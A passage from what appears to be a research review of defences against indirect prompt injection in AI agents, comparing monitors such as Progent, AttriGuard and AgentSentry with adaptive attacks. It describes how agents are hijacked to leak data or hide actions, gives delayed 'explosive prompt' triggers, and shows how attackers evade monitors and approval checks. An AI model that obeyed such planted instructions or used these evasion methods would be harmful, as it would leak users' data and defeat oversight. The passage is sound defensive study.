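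Another gap is in the text the agent shows to people. A PDF might contain a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL could prevent the agent from sending the file but still repeat the line in a summary, and an employee might obey it. Tallam and Miller recommend having another model check each answer for such instructions. This check and the screening of requests both rely on recognising attacks, so they share the weaknesses of other filters. They can cover cases that labels miss, but without CaMeL's guarantee.

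Information can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits. Differences in running time, or errors that occur only for certain secret values, can also leak information. Proposed fixes include limiting loops that depend on private data, combining repeated requests into one and making operations take constant time.

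Tallam and Miller estimate that using a second model to process ten emails could add more than ten seconds. They suggest storing plans for common requests, using ordinary code to read structured data, and sending similar items to the quarantined model together. They report that stored plans and ordinary parsers cut token use and delay by up to 50%, but the figure comes from internal tests that they don't describe.

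The policies also take work to write and maintain. A company with hundreds of tools could accumulate hundreds of Python functions with duplicated or conflicting rules. Tallam and Miller would replace these functions with shared rules in a language designed for access policies. Willison was also uneasy about any system that expects users to think about security policies.

To reduce the number of requests for approval, Tallam and Miller divide actions into three tiers:

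| Tier | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Listing calendar events | A basic check of the data's origin |
| Yellow | Moving a file to a shared folder | A quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted |
| Red | Sending an email or a payment | Full capability checks and multi-factor approval |

Forwarding the payslip and sending the honest reply to the colleague would both fall in the red tier, so the mailbox assistant would still interrupt its user often. The yellow example is riskier than its tier suggests, because moving a file to a shared folder can give new people access to it. A policy that sets tiers by type of action would miss this unless it also compared the folder's members with the people allowed to read the file.

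Their most ambitious proposal is to replace restricted Python with a small language that has bounded loops and capability labels built into its types. Developers could then try to prove mathematically that secret inputs affect public outputs only through approved channels. CaMeLoT later showed that software can check some rules on CaMeL's existing Python programs before they run, but the interpreter still has to check rules about who may read the data.

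## The case for checking actions instead of text

CaMeL and FIDES check tool calls, but their checks depend on labels that software has to assign when data arrives and carry through every later step. Developers can also compare a call with what the user asked for, which doesn't require knowing where the call's data came from.

The main argument for checking actions is that an injected instruction does no outside harm until the agent acts on it. *APEX* (2026) calls the point where the agent acts the "execution boundary". The courier's line might reach the mailbox assistant in an email, a saved note or another agent's message, and the assistant might follow it immediately or twenty steps later. But the assistant can send the payslip out only by calling the sending tool, so one check in front of that tool covers every entry point and any delay.

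Checking actions assumes that every action passes through the check and that the check can identify which actions the user wanted. A runtime monitor can compare each call with fixed rules or test what caused it. Developers can also withhold some of the agent's powers so that it can't make certain harmful calls.

### Rules about tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that enforces a privilege policy, a list of rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Ordinary code applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason so the agent can continue with the task.

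A policy for the mailbox assistant could allow it to read today's email, read the calendar and send email only to the colleague's address. Forwarding the payslip would break the last rule. However, the user's request doesn't contain the colleague's address, so nobody can write that rule before the assistant opens the mailbox.

Progent therefore has a model write an initial policy from the request and propose changes as tools return data. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

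$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent requires approval for any policy change that doesn't narrow the set of allowed calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly maintained utility. About 6% of policy changes needed approval. However, utility depends on which model writes the policies. Progent reduced utility far more in the CapLite experiments, where small open models wrote them.

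### Whether an attacker can influence the policy

In Progent, the model that proposes policy changes reads the same emails as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises these updates for relying on prompts, and recommends that a separate model evaluate the updates in isolation from the agent.

Progent limits this risk in two ways. Before it sees the tool return, a model decides whether an update is needed. If another model then reads the courier's line and proposes to allow the outside address, the solver detects that the change adds a permission.

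This protection depends on the initial policy. If the policy allows email to anyone because the colleague's address is still unknown, the assistant can forward the payslip to an attacker without any policy change. An update that allowed only the attacker's address would also count as a reduction in permissions. If the initial policy allows no email, somebody has to approve the colleague's address.

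Shi and colleagues set Progent to accept every expansion, as a careless user might, so the 1.0% figure reflects how rarely GPT-4o wrote a policy that let an attack through, not the protection that approvals provide. The initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from the security company LaunchSafe, describes an attack on the policy-writing model. The payload presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may reflect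 a weak attack more than a strong defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, and utility under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Another option is to write the rules before any task begins. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts reusable rules for a deterministic checker. The model's instructions let it use evidence of attacks to remove or restrict permissions, but never to add them.

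APEX also sets its rules before the agent reads untrusted text, but the rules can refer to values the agent finds later. It turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and how the agent may obtain each argument. For the mailbox assistant, the contract could require the reply to go to the sender of the email that asks for a meeting. Code would then check the proposed recipient against that email. A model may still have to decide which email is the meeting request, and the courier could try to imitate one.

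APEX also plants random tokens in parts of the untrusted content that should not supply any legitimate value for the task. If a token appears in a proposed call, the agent has used information it shouldn't have, and APEX blocks the call. Attack success was 0% on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth.

### How precise the rules need to be

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four monitors on 33 variants of harmful calls. The variants included calls that added a recipient to a list or used a file path that led out of the permitted folder.

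| What the monitor checks | Harmful variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| The tool's name | 27 |
| The tool and its arguments, with simple checks | 18 |
| The tool and its arguments, with stricter checks | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 |

They then tested the task-specific monitor with two real models and fixed attacks, using 156 attack attempts per model. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, proposed the attacker's call in 64% of attempts, and the monitor let the call through in 1.3% of all attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. The attacks therefore hijacked the model most of the time, but the attacker's call rarely got past the monitor.

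### Checking below the agent's software

A monitor placed between the agent and its tools misses actions that don't pass through it. Progent's proxy version, for instance, cannot protect tools built into the agent. Coding agents are especially hard to monitor because one shell command can start many other programs.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the operating system's kernel, which controls access to files, programs and the network. Programs request this access through system calls. The paper's monitor, Argus, compares the agent's system calls with the user's task, using fixed checks for common behaviour and an analysis of meaning for unclear cases. It stops only the offending process and tells the agent what happened so that the agent can try another way. If the agent uses up its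 retries, Argus ends the session.

Kashyap and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot. Text in a source file or issue could make the agent edit a settings file so that commands no longer needed the user's confirmation, and then run the attacker's command. Argus runs outside the agent's control, so changing that setting would not switch it off.

In tests with four models and 126 attack runs, Argus stopped 61.1% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their utility. But it is hard to tell from a system call what the user wanted. For the mailbox assistant, a legitimate reply and a forwarded payslip might both appear as a connection to the same mail server.

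### Testing what caused a call

AttriGuard, built by He and colleagues, reruns each step with the tool returns rewritten to keep the facts but no longer read as instructions. A call that follows from the user's request should appear again, while one caused by a payload should disappear. This check doesn't need a list of permitted calls.

Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent proposes call $c$ at step $t$. Let $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ be the same probability if tool returns could supply facts but could not steer the agent. He and colleagues define the control effect of the tool returns as

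$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

A large value means that outside text drove the call. Suppliers of closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a single rerun as a substitute. Suppose the mailbox assistant has read the emails and calendar and proposes two calls, one replying to the colleague and one forwarding the payslip:

1. AttriGuard holds both calls.
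2. A helper model rewrites the tool returns. It turns structured data into sentences and commands into statements, so the courier's line becomes "The text states that the payroll message should be forwarded." A stricter setting also weakens claimed reasons, such as a statement that the parcel cannot be released otherwise.
3. AttriGuard queries the assistant again with the same request, the same earlier calls and the rewritten tool returns. Keeping the earlier calls fixed prevents small differences between runs from building up.
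4. This time the assistant proposes only a reply to the colleague, with slightly different wording.
5. AttriGuard compares the two sets of calls. It would reject a call to a tool that the rerun didn't use and accept a call with identical arguments. Here both original calls use the sending tool, but neither matches exactly, so a judge model decides whether each one fits the user's request.
6. If the judge decides correctly, AttriGuard sends the original reply and blocks the forwarded payslip. The assistant receives a warning and continues.

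The outcome in this example depends on a model's judgement because the attack uses a tool that the task also needs. If the payload had been an instruction to make a payment, AttriGuard would have blocked it without using the judge.

An ordinary run of the example takes three tool calls. AttriGuard would add at most three reruns, rewrite the emails and the calendar, and call the judge whenever arguments differed.

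He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed attacks. Of the 944 attack cases, they first removed 62 that involved text-only harm or full delegation. Attack success on the remaining cases was 0%. With Llama 3.3 70B, utility without an attack fell from 59.8% to 54.3%, and the average time per task under attack rose from 14 to 41 seconds.

With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when the helper model only turned structured data into sentences, and none succeeded when it also rewrote commands. Giving the agent only the rewritten text also stopped the attacks, but utility under attack was 54.4% instead of 67.0%. AttriGuard therefore uses the rewritten text only for the test and lets the agent work from the original.

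He et al. also gave an attacker who knew the defence up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. The corresponding rates for the PromptArmor filter were 29.5% and 41.0%.

### Finding the turn where outside text took over

An agent may read a payload several steps before acting on it. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to identify the turn at which the payload takes control. Whenever a tool returns data, AgentSentry simulates the agent's next step twice without running any tools, once with the user's request and once with a fixed test question. The test question asks the model to quote any text meant to direct the agent and name the action that text would lead to. Code then deletes the quoted passages, and AgentSentry repeats both simulations.

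With the settings Zhang and colleagues used, two scores determine whether there has been an immediate takeover:

- $S^L = 1$ if the agent's proposed call disappears when AgentSentry deletes the passages but keeps the user's request.
- $S^M = 1$ if the action found with the test question disappears as well.

If both scores are 1, AgentSentry removes the passages from the agent's context and has the agent choose again. It also looks for trends over three turns and for later calls that match an action it identified earlier.

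In one test, a calendar event contained an instruction to read the user's unread email and forward it. The test question revealed this at the first turn, but the agent continued the user's task, looking up a contact and creating a lunch event. The agent would have made both calls without the instruction, so AgentSentry allowed them. At the third turn the agent proposed to read the email, but it no longer proposed this when AgentSentry deleted the instruction. The agent then finished the user's task without reading or forwarding the email.

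Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with AttriGuard on AgentDojo. The table shows their results for Qwen3-Max, with attack success averaged over three types of attack. The last column covers only one type of attack in the Workspace suite.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks with an intervention | Utility without attack | Model calls per attacked task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 4.5 |
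| AttriGuard | 7.3% | 23.7% | 76.3% | 7.9 |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 4.1% | 80.4% | 9.6 |

AttriGuard did worse here than in its designers' tests. Zhang and colleagues used different models and AgentDojo's full set of attacks, which may explain part of the difference. AttriGuard intervened in nearly a quarter of harmless tasks but lowered utility by only about nine points, so the agent probably recovered from many interventions.

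AgentSentry was less reliable over longer delays. In tests where up to 24 items separated the payload from its effect, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. A check before the final call can catch a delayed attack in principle, but AgentSentry also has to find the text that caused the call.

### Limits on combined powers

Developers can avoid judging individual calls if the agent lacks a capability that the attack needs. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, June 2026) discusses a proposal that no agent should have all three at once.

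Meta's Rule of Two, published in 2025, is similar but broader. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires human supervision or another reliable check. The ability to change things matters because an attacker can make an agent delete files without any external communication.

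The mailbox assistant has all three powers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an email agent could read messages only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox or send email only to approved recipients. Hiding the payslip or the courier's notice would leave a gap in the summary the user asked for. Limiting recipients would probably interfere least with this task, provided the colleague is on the approved list.

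### Asking the user

If an agent needs all three powers, the user can confirm its most important actions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that it may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through the requests.

Approving the sending tool for a whole session would cover the forwarded payslip as well as the reply. It is safer for the user to approve each exact message, including its recipient, text and attachments. Ordinary code should display those details, because a hijacked agent could describe the message misleadingly.

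Approving exact calls means answering more requests, and an attacker can take advantage of this by having the agent ask repeatedly. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, the chance of approving at least one out of twenty is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Fatigue makes this worse. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests at first and becomes 7% less likely to catch one after each request. After ten requests, this reviewer would catch only about 44%. Without a monitor, a fully hijacked model always got a severe action approved, and it still succeeded 92.6% of the time when the simulation left out fatigue and the effect of repeated requests. Aljumaily and colleagues propose a fixed limit on requests per task, after which the software refuses any more.

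In the same simulation, asking the reviewer about only the most severe calls added no protection beyond the task-specific monitor, which had already blocked all the harmful ones. Reviewing less severe calls after the agent had read untrusted content reduced a hijacked model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and required about 0.6 requests per ordinary task. All these results assume how the reviewer behaves, so they don't show how often real people make mistakes. They suggest reserving approval for calls that the rules allow but can't identify as safe or harmful.

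### Harmful calls that match the request

Some harmful calls are ones the user would expect the agent to make. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as steering a shopping agent towards the attacker's product. *APEX* excludes authorised replies whose content the attacker controls.

Tests of what caused an action have the same weakness. Every successful adaptive attack on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website, typically by mentioning that more information was available there. The visit was a plausible part of the task, so the call appeared again in the rerun. Two of the 19 working attacks designed against AgentSentry also got past it. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to delete.

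Stricter rules can still limit the damage. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, 23.1% of attacks got past the task-specific monitor without human review. None of these was severe. They were actions such as writing a false report or putting a malicious link in a permitted email.

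## Whether checks that read text survive an attacker who adapts

Both filters and trained models have brought reported attack success rates close to zero on fixed test sets. PromptArmor stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign reports a rate of about 2%. Critics think such results mean little, because a real attacker writes the payload after the defence is in place and can change it when it fails. The courier can word the request to forward the payslip in many ways, and a filter or trained model has to handle them all.

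*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) tested this objection on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### How the search works

All of their attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate payloads.
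2. Put each one into the defended system and score how close it came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use the scores and responses to decide what to propose next.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. Gradient methods use the model's internal values to choose which tokens to swap, and they consider these methods unreliable on language models. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which in these tests had five tries per session and learned from 32 sessions for each example. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of payloads and has a language model rewrite the better ones. In the fourth kind, people write and revise the payloads themselves.

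The attacks on AgentDojo relied mostly on the evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier payloads after seeing how the target had responded to them, and a critic model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The scores let the search build on near misses before its first success, which a yes-or-no result would not have allowed. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios, and a scenario counted as broken if any query worked. Its success rates are therefore much higher than the chance that a single attempt would succeed.

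### What happened to the defences

The table shows results for two models. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table leaves out that column.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
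| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| ProtectAI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

With spotlighting, fixed attacks succeeded least often when the agent ran on Meta-SecAlign, at 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded in 99% of scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting did reduce the search's success rate, from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break that model too, though they did not test this.

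They describe spotlighting as marking text with delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had advised against. However, the published payloads that beat it make the attacker's action look like a routine step that the user's task requires. They don't forge the closing delimiter, so a secret marker alone would probably not have stopped them.

The trained models did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, usually by imitating a system message, and the search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of scenarios. Both defences train the model on attacks prepared in advance, an approach that Nasr and colleagues point out had already failed in image recognition.

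Many of the payloads that got past the detectors contained no obvious attempt to override anything and read like ordinary office notes about procedure. A detector strict enough to catch these would flag many more harmless emails, and ProtectAI and PIGuard had already cut the Gemini agent's utility from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

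### What human attackers found

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest on AgentDojo scenarios, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants found 265 working attacks against spotlighting and 178 against repeating the user's request. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours people somewhat, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once.

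A larger contest took place in late 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. One attack made an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

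Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability did not explain the spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who beats a strong model can therefore often reuse the attack on weaker ones, but practising on a weak model does little to prepare an attacker for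 a strong one.

These models are now old, and the contest's attacks have become another fixed test set. GPT-5.6 resisted every contest attack that OpenAI reran against it, and recent Gemini models let through fewer than 1%.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 3% chance and 50 attempts, this gives

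$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

So a defence that stops 97% of attempts would fail about 78% of the time against someone who can try 50 payloads.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how an attacker's success grows with repeated attempts. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacker model had up to 15 attempts at one of three defending models. The attacker remembered earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each time.

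| Defending model | Success on first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt. Jain and colleagues' summary for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The defending models had no tools in these tests, and code checked their written output for things such as a leaked password or a forbidden approval, so the rates don't show how often an agent would have acted.

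The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can err in either direction when they aren't. It underestimates attackers who learn from failure. In three of the scenarios, with 15 attempts each, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one that couldn't see them won none of 36. Feedback helps even when attempts are few. In *CoER* (2026), a trained attacker with three injections per task succeeded 38.8% of the time with full feedback and 29.6% without any.

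Differences between tasks, by contrast, reduce the share of tasks an attacker breaks. Suppose the average chance is still 3%, but half the tasks have a 6% chance per attempt and the other half can't be broken. After 50 attempts on each, the attacker would have broken about 48% of tasks instead of 78%. The Gray Swan contest shows a similar gap. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. At a constant 0.5% chance per attempt, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have been broken, but only 13 were.

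If a detector always gives the same answer for the same text, an attacker whose payload is rejected has to try something new, because resending it will fail every time. A payload that has worked once is likely to work again. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attempts against the same model, 67% succeeded, compared with 12% against a different model.

The defending model can also learn from earlier attempts. In one set of tests, letting it remember them cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 32%. An email assistant that handles each message in a new session would not have this advantage.

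### Whether real attackers have the budget

The main objection to these results is that the test attackers have unrealistic advantages. In the Gray Swan contest, participants saw the conversation before writing their payload and knew which action they had to trigger. They also attacked models with the suppliers' extra filters switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

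Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, also concede, about their own automated attacker, that real attackers rarely know the target system and that every failed attempt could expose them. The courier doesn't know what the user will ask the assistant to do today and sees no transcript afterwards. If no payslip arrives, the courier can't tell whether a filter deleted the line, the model ignored it or the user never opened the mailbox.

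The attacker could practise elsewhere first, but only on a system similar to the target. Hofer and colleagues found that payloads optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would need access to the model the agent uses. For a commercial assistant, that may only require opening an account.

OpenAI has shown that practice of this sort can work. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker model a description of an AI-run vending machine business in their office and a simulation to practise on. The model then attacked the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Computing power is hardly a barrier either, since Damianakis and Psounis report that one attempt with their method takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time. The budget argument is therefore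 fairly strong for a private system that outsiders can't copy, but weak for a product that anyone can buy.

Another reply is that several imperfect layers make an attack take more work. The median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard, counting only scenarios that the search eventually broke. If each attempt had a 5% chance of alerting someone, the attacker would have about a 49% chance of being noticed within 13 attempts and about 91% within 46. This helps only if the attempts happen on the defender's system, because the defender can't see an attacker practising on a copy. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past combinations of guardrails. But a well-chosen layer can still make a large difference. Anthropic's safeguards stopped nearly all the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser.

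### Newer models against newer attackers

Defenders can also answer that the criticism of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign no longer applies to the best training methods. SecPO searches for new attacks during training, and OpenAI trains attacking and defending models against each other. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack successive OpenAI models in a copy of the Gray Swan scenarios, which they had held out of training. On average, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, even without the other safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. On harder sets of attacks and tasks, also held out, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers describe robustness as "far from solved".

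Google DeepMind's latest test supports that assessment. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 attacking agents work in teams of two, share notes and build on each other's best payloads. Each agent had 20 queries per scenario, 320 in total. The attackers' goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the target agent was booking a tutor, so a model couldn't pass simply by refusing to do damage.

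The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Defending model | Resisted after 150 queries | Resisted after 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |

Training has made progress, since Argon resisted attacks far better than the other models. But its failures grew faster than they would if every query had the same chance of success. In that case, a 13% break rate after 150 queries would rise to about 26% after 320, but the swarm broke 34% of scenarios.

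The result also depended on which model the attacking agents used. When they ran on any of three older Gemini models, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 queries. A high score against today's attacker may therefore not last once attackers have a stronger model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. They switched off Google's protections outside the model for this test, so the figures don't describe Google's products.

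### Whether defences outside the model have faced equal tests

Most defences outside the model have not been tested against attacks this strong. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other defences that plan before reading, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Learning to Inject* (2026) excludes them for a similar reason. These exclusions count partly in favour of isolation, since no wording can add a step to a plan the agent has already fixed. But they also leave untested the attacks that such systems do allow, such as supplying a false address. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

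One of the 12 defences, MELON, does check actions, and it failed. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool returns. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats it as injected. An attacker who knew this could write a payload that triggered the call during the user's task but not during the summary, and such attacks succeeded in 95% of scenarios. Moving a check from text to actions therefore doesn't help much if the attacker's text can still influence the check's result.

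AttriGuard also compares two runs, but it keeps the user's request in both, which makes that trick harder. In an adaptive test, it held up much better than the PromptArmor filter, even though the attacker had a description of the defence and, where possible, information about which calls it had blocked. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a text check and an action check under the same adaptive attack, but He and colleagues, who ran it, also designed AttriGuard.

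Fixed code has done well in a narrower setting. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that refined its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code, which checked finished answers before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Monitoring an agent is harder because the same tool call can be right for one request and harmful for another.

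In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* said it was still unknown whether monitors of tool calls would withstand a strong, optimised attack. It proposed a test in which the attacker knows the monitor's policy and tries, among other things, to forge data labels and trick users into approving harmful calls. Ma and colleagues have since run adaptive attacks on Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL, but they regard their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by optimising against the exact models a system uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has launched a bug bounty for attacks on production agents, which would test models together with the software around them.

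## Whether a check on arrival catches instructions that wait for a later turn

In most of the tests so far, the attacker wanted the agent to act during the task in which it read the payload. An attacker can instead plant a dormant instruction, which waits for a later event. Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant only for a summary of today's email. The courier's notice tells the assistant to forward the payroll message to an outside address once the user thanks it. The assistant writes an accurate summary and does nothing else. The user then types "thanks", and the assistant forwards the payroll message.

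The delayed instruction arrives in full during the first turn (a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response), so a filter can examine all of it then. But a detector trained on immediate commands may let it through because it doesn't call for immediate action. A check at the second turn can also miss the instruction if it examines only the newest message, which is a harmless word from a trusted user, and not the tool return from the previous turn that contains the instruction.

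### Matched tests of delayed and immediate attacks

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, compared delayed attacks with immediate ones that had the same goal. They call the delayed kind an explosive prompt and build it from four parts:

- a payload;
- a trigger, the later event that should set it off;
- a condition word, such as "if" or "once", that ties the payload to the trigger;
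- optional framing text, such as a claim about the model's role.

A template puts a condition word, a trigger and a payload in order. With 32 templates, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 payloads, the generator can produce 798,720 combinations before it adds any framing.

The main experiment used 896 matched pairs of malicious instructions. Both instructions in a pair had the same goal, carrier document and AgentDojo setting, but one was a plain command and the other was conditional on something the user would say later. The pairs covered all four AgentDojo suites and nine kinds of goal, including financial fraud and credential theft.

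Each test had two turns:

1. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of their email. While doing it, the agent reads the document with the attacker's text.
2. The user sends a harmless message that contains the trigger.

Both versions went through both turns with the same user messages. An attack succeeded if, at either turn, the agent made the tool call the goal required and AgentDojo ran it.

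| Model | Plain command | Explosive prompt | Explosive prompt, second turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.0% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | 15.3% |

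The plain command never caused a malicious call at the second turn on any model, so the extra turn alone does not explain why the explosive prompts did better. On most models, the explosive prompts also stayed dormant until the trigger. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which often acted on the payload at the first turn.

Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that delay helps an attacker most against models that reliably refuse plain commands. Grok-4.20 and Llama 3.1 70B fit that pattern, but the two Qwen models refused every plain command and followed only 2.1% of explosive prompts. None of the seven models is a current frontier model, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents in use now.

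Closing remarks such as "thanks" and "bye" were the most effective triggers on most models. With Grok-4.20, 59.6% of attacks with these triggers succeeded, compared with 19.3% when the trigger was a request for action. Users often end a conversation this way, and are probably paying less attention by then. A condition could also limit an attack to one person, one kind of task or one date, but Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test those.

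They then tried 30 attacks of each kind on nine products, eight of them coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. The user asked the agent to download and read a repository whose README file contained the attacker's text, then sent a follow-up message that contained the trigger. Explosive prompts succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, and plain commands in at most 3%. For the coding agents, success meant that data the researchers had planted reached a server they controlled. Half of the explosive prompts worked on the ninth product, Google Assistant, with effects such as deleting calendar events.

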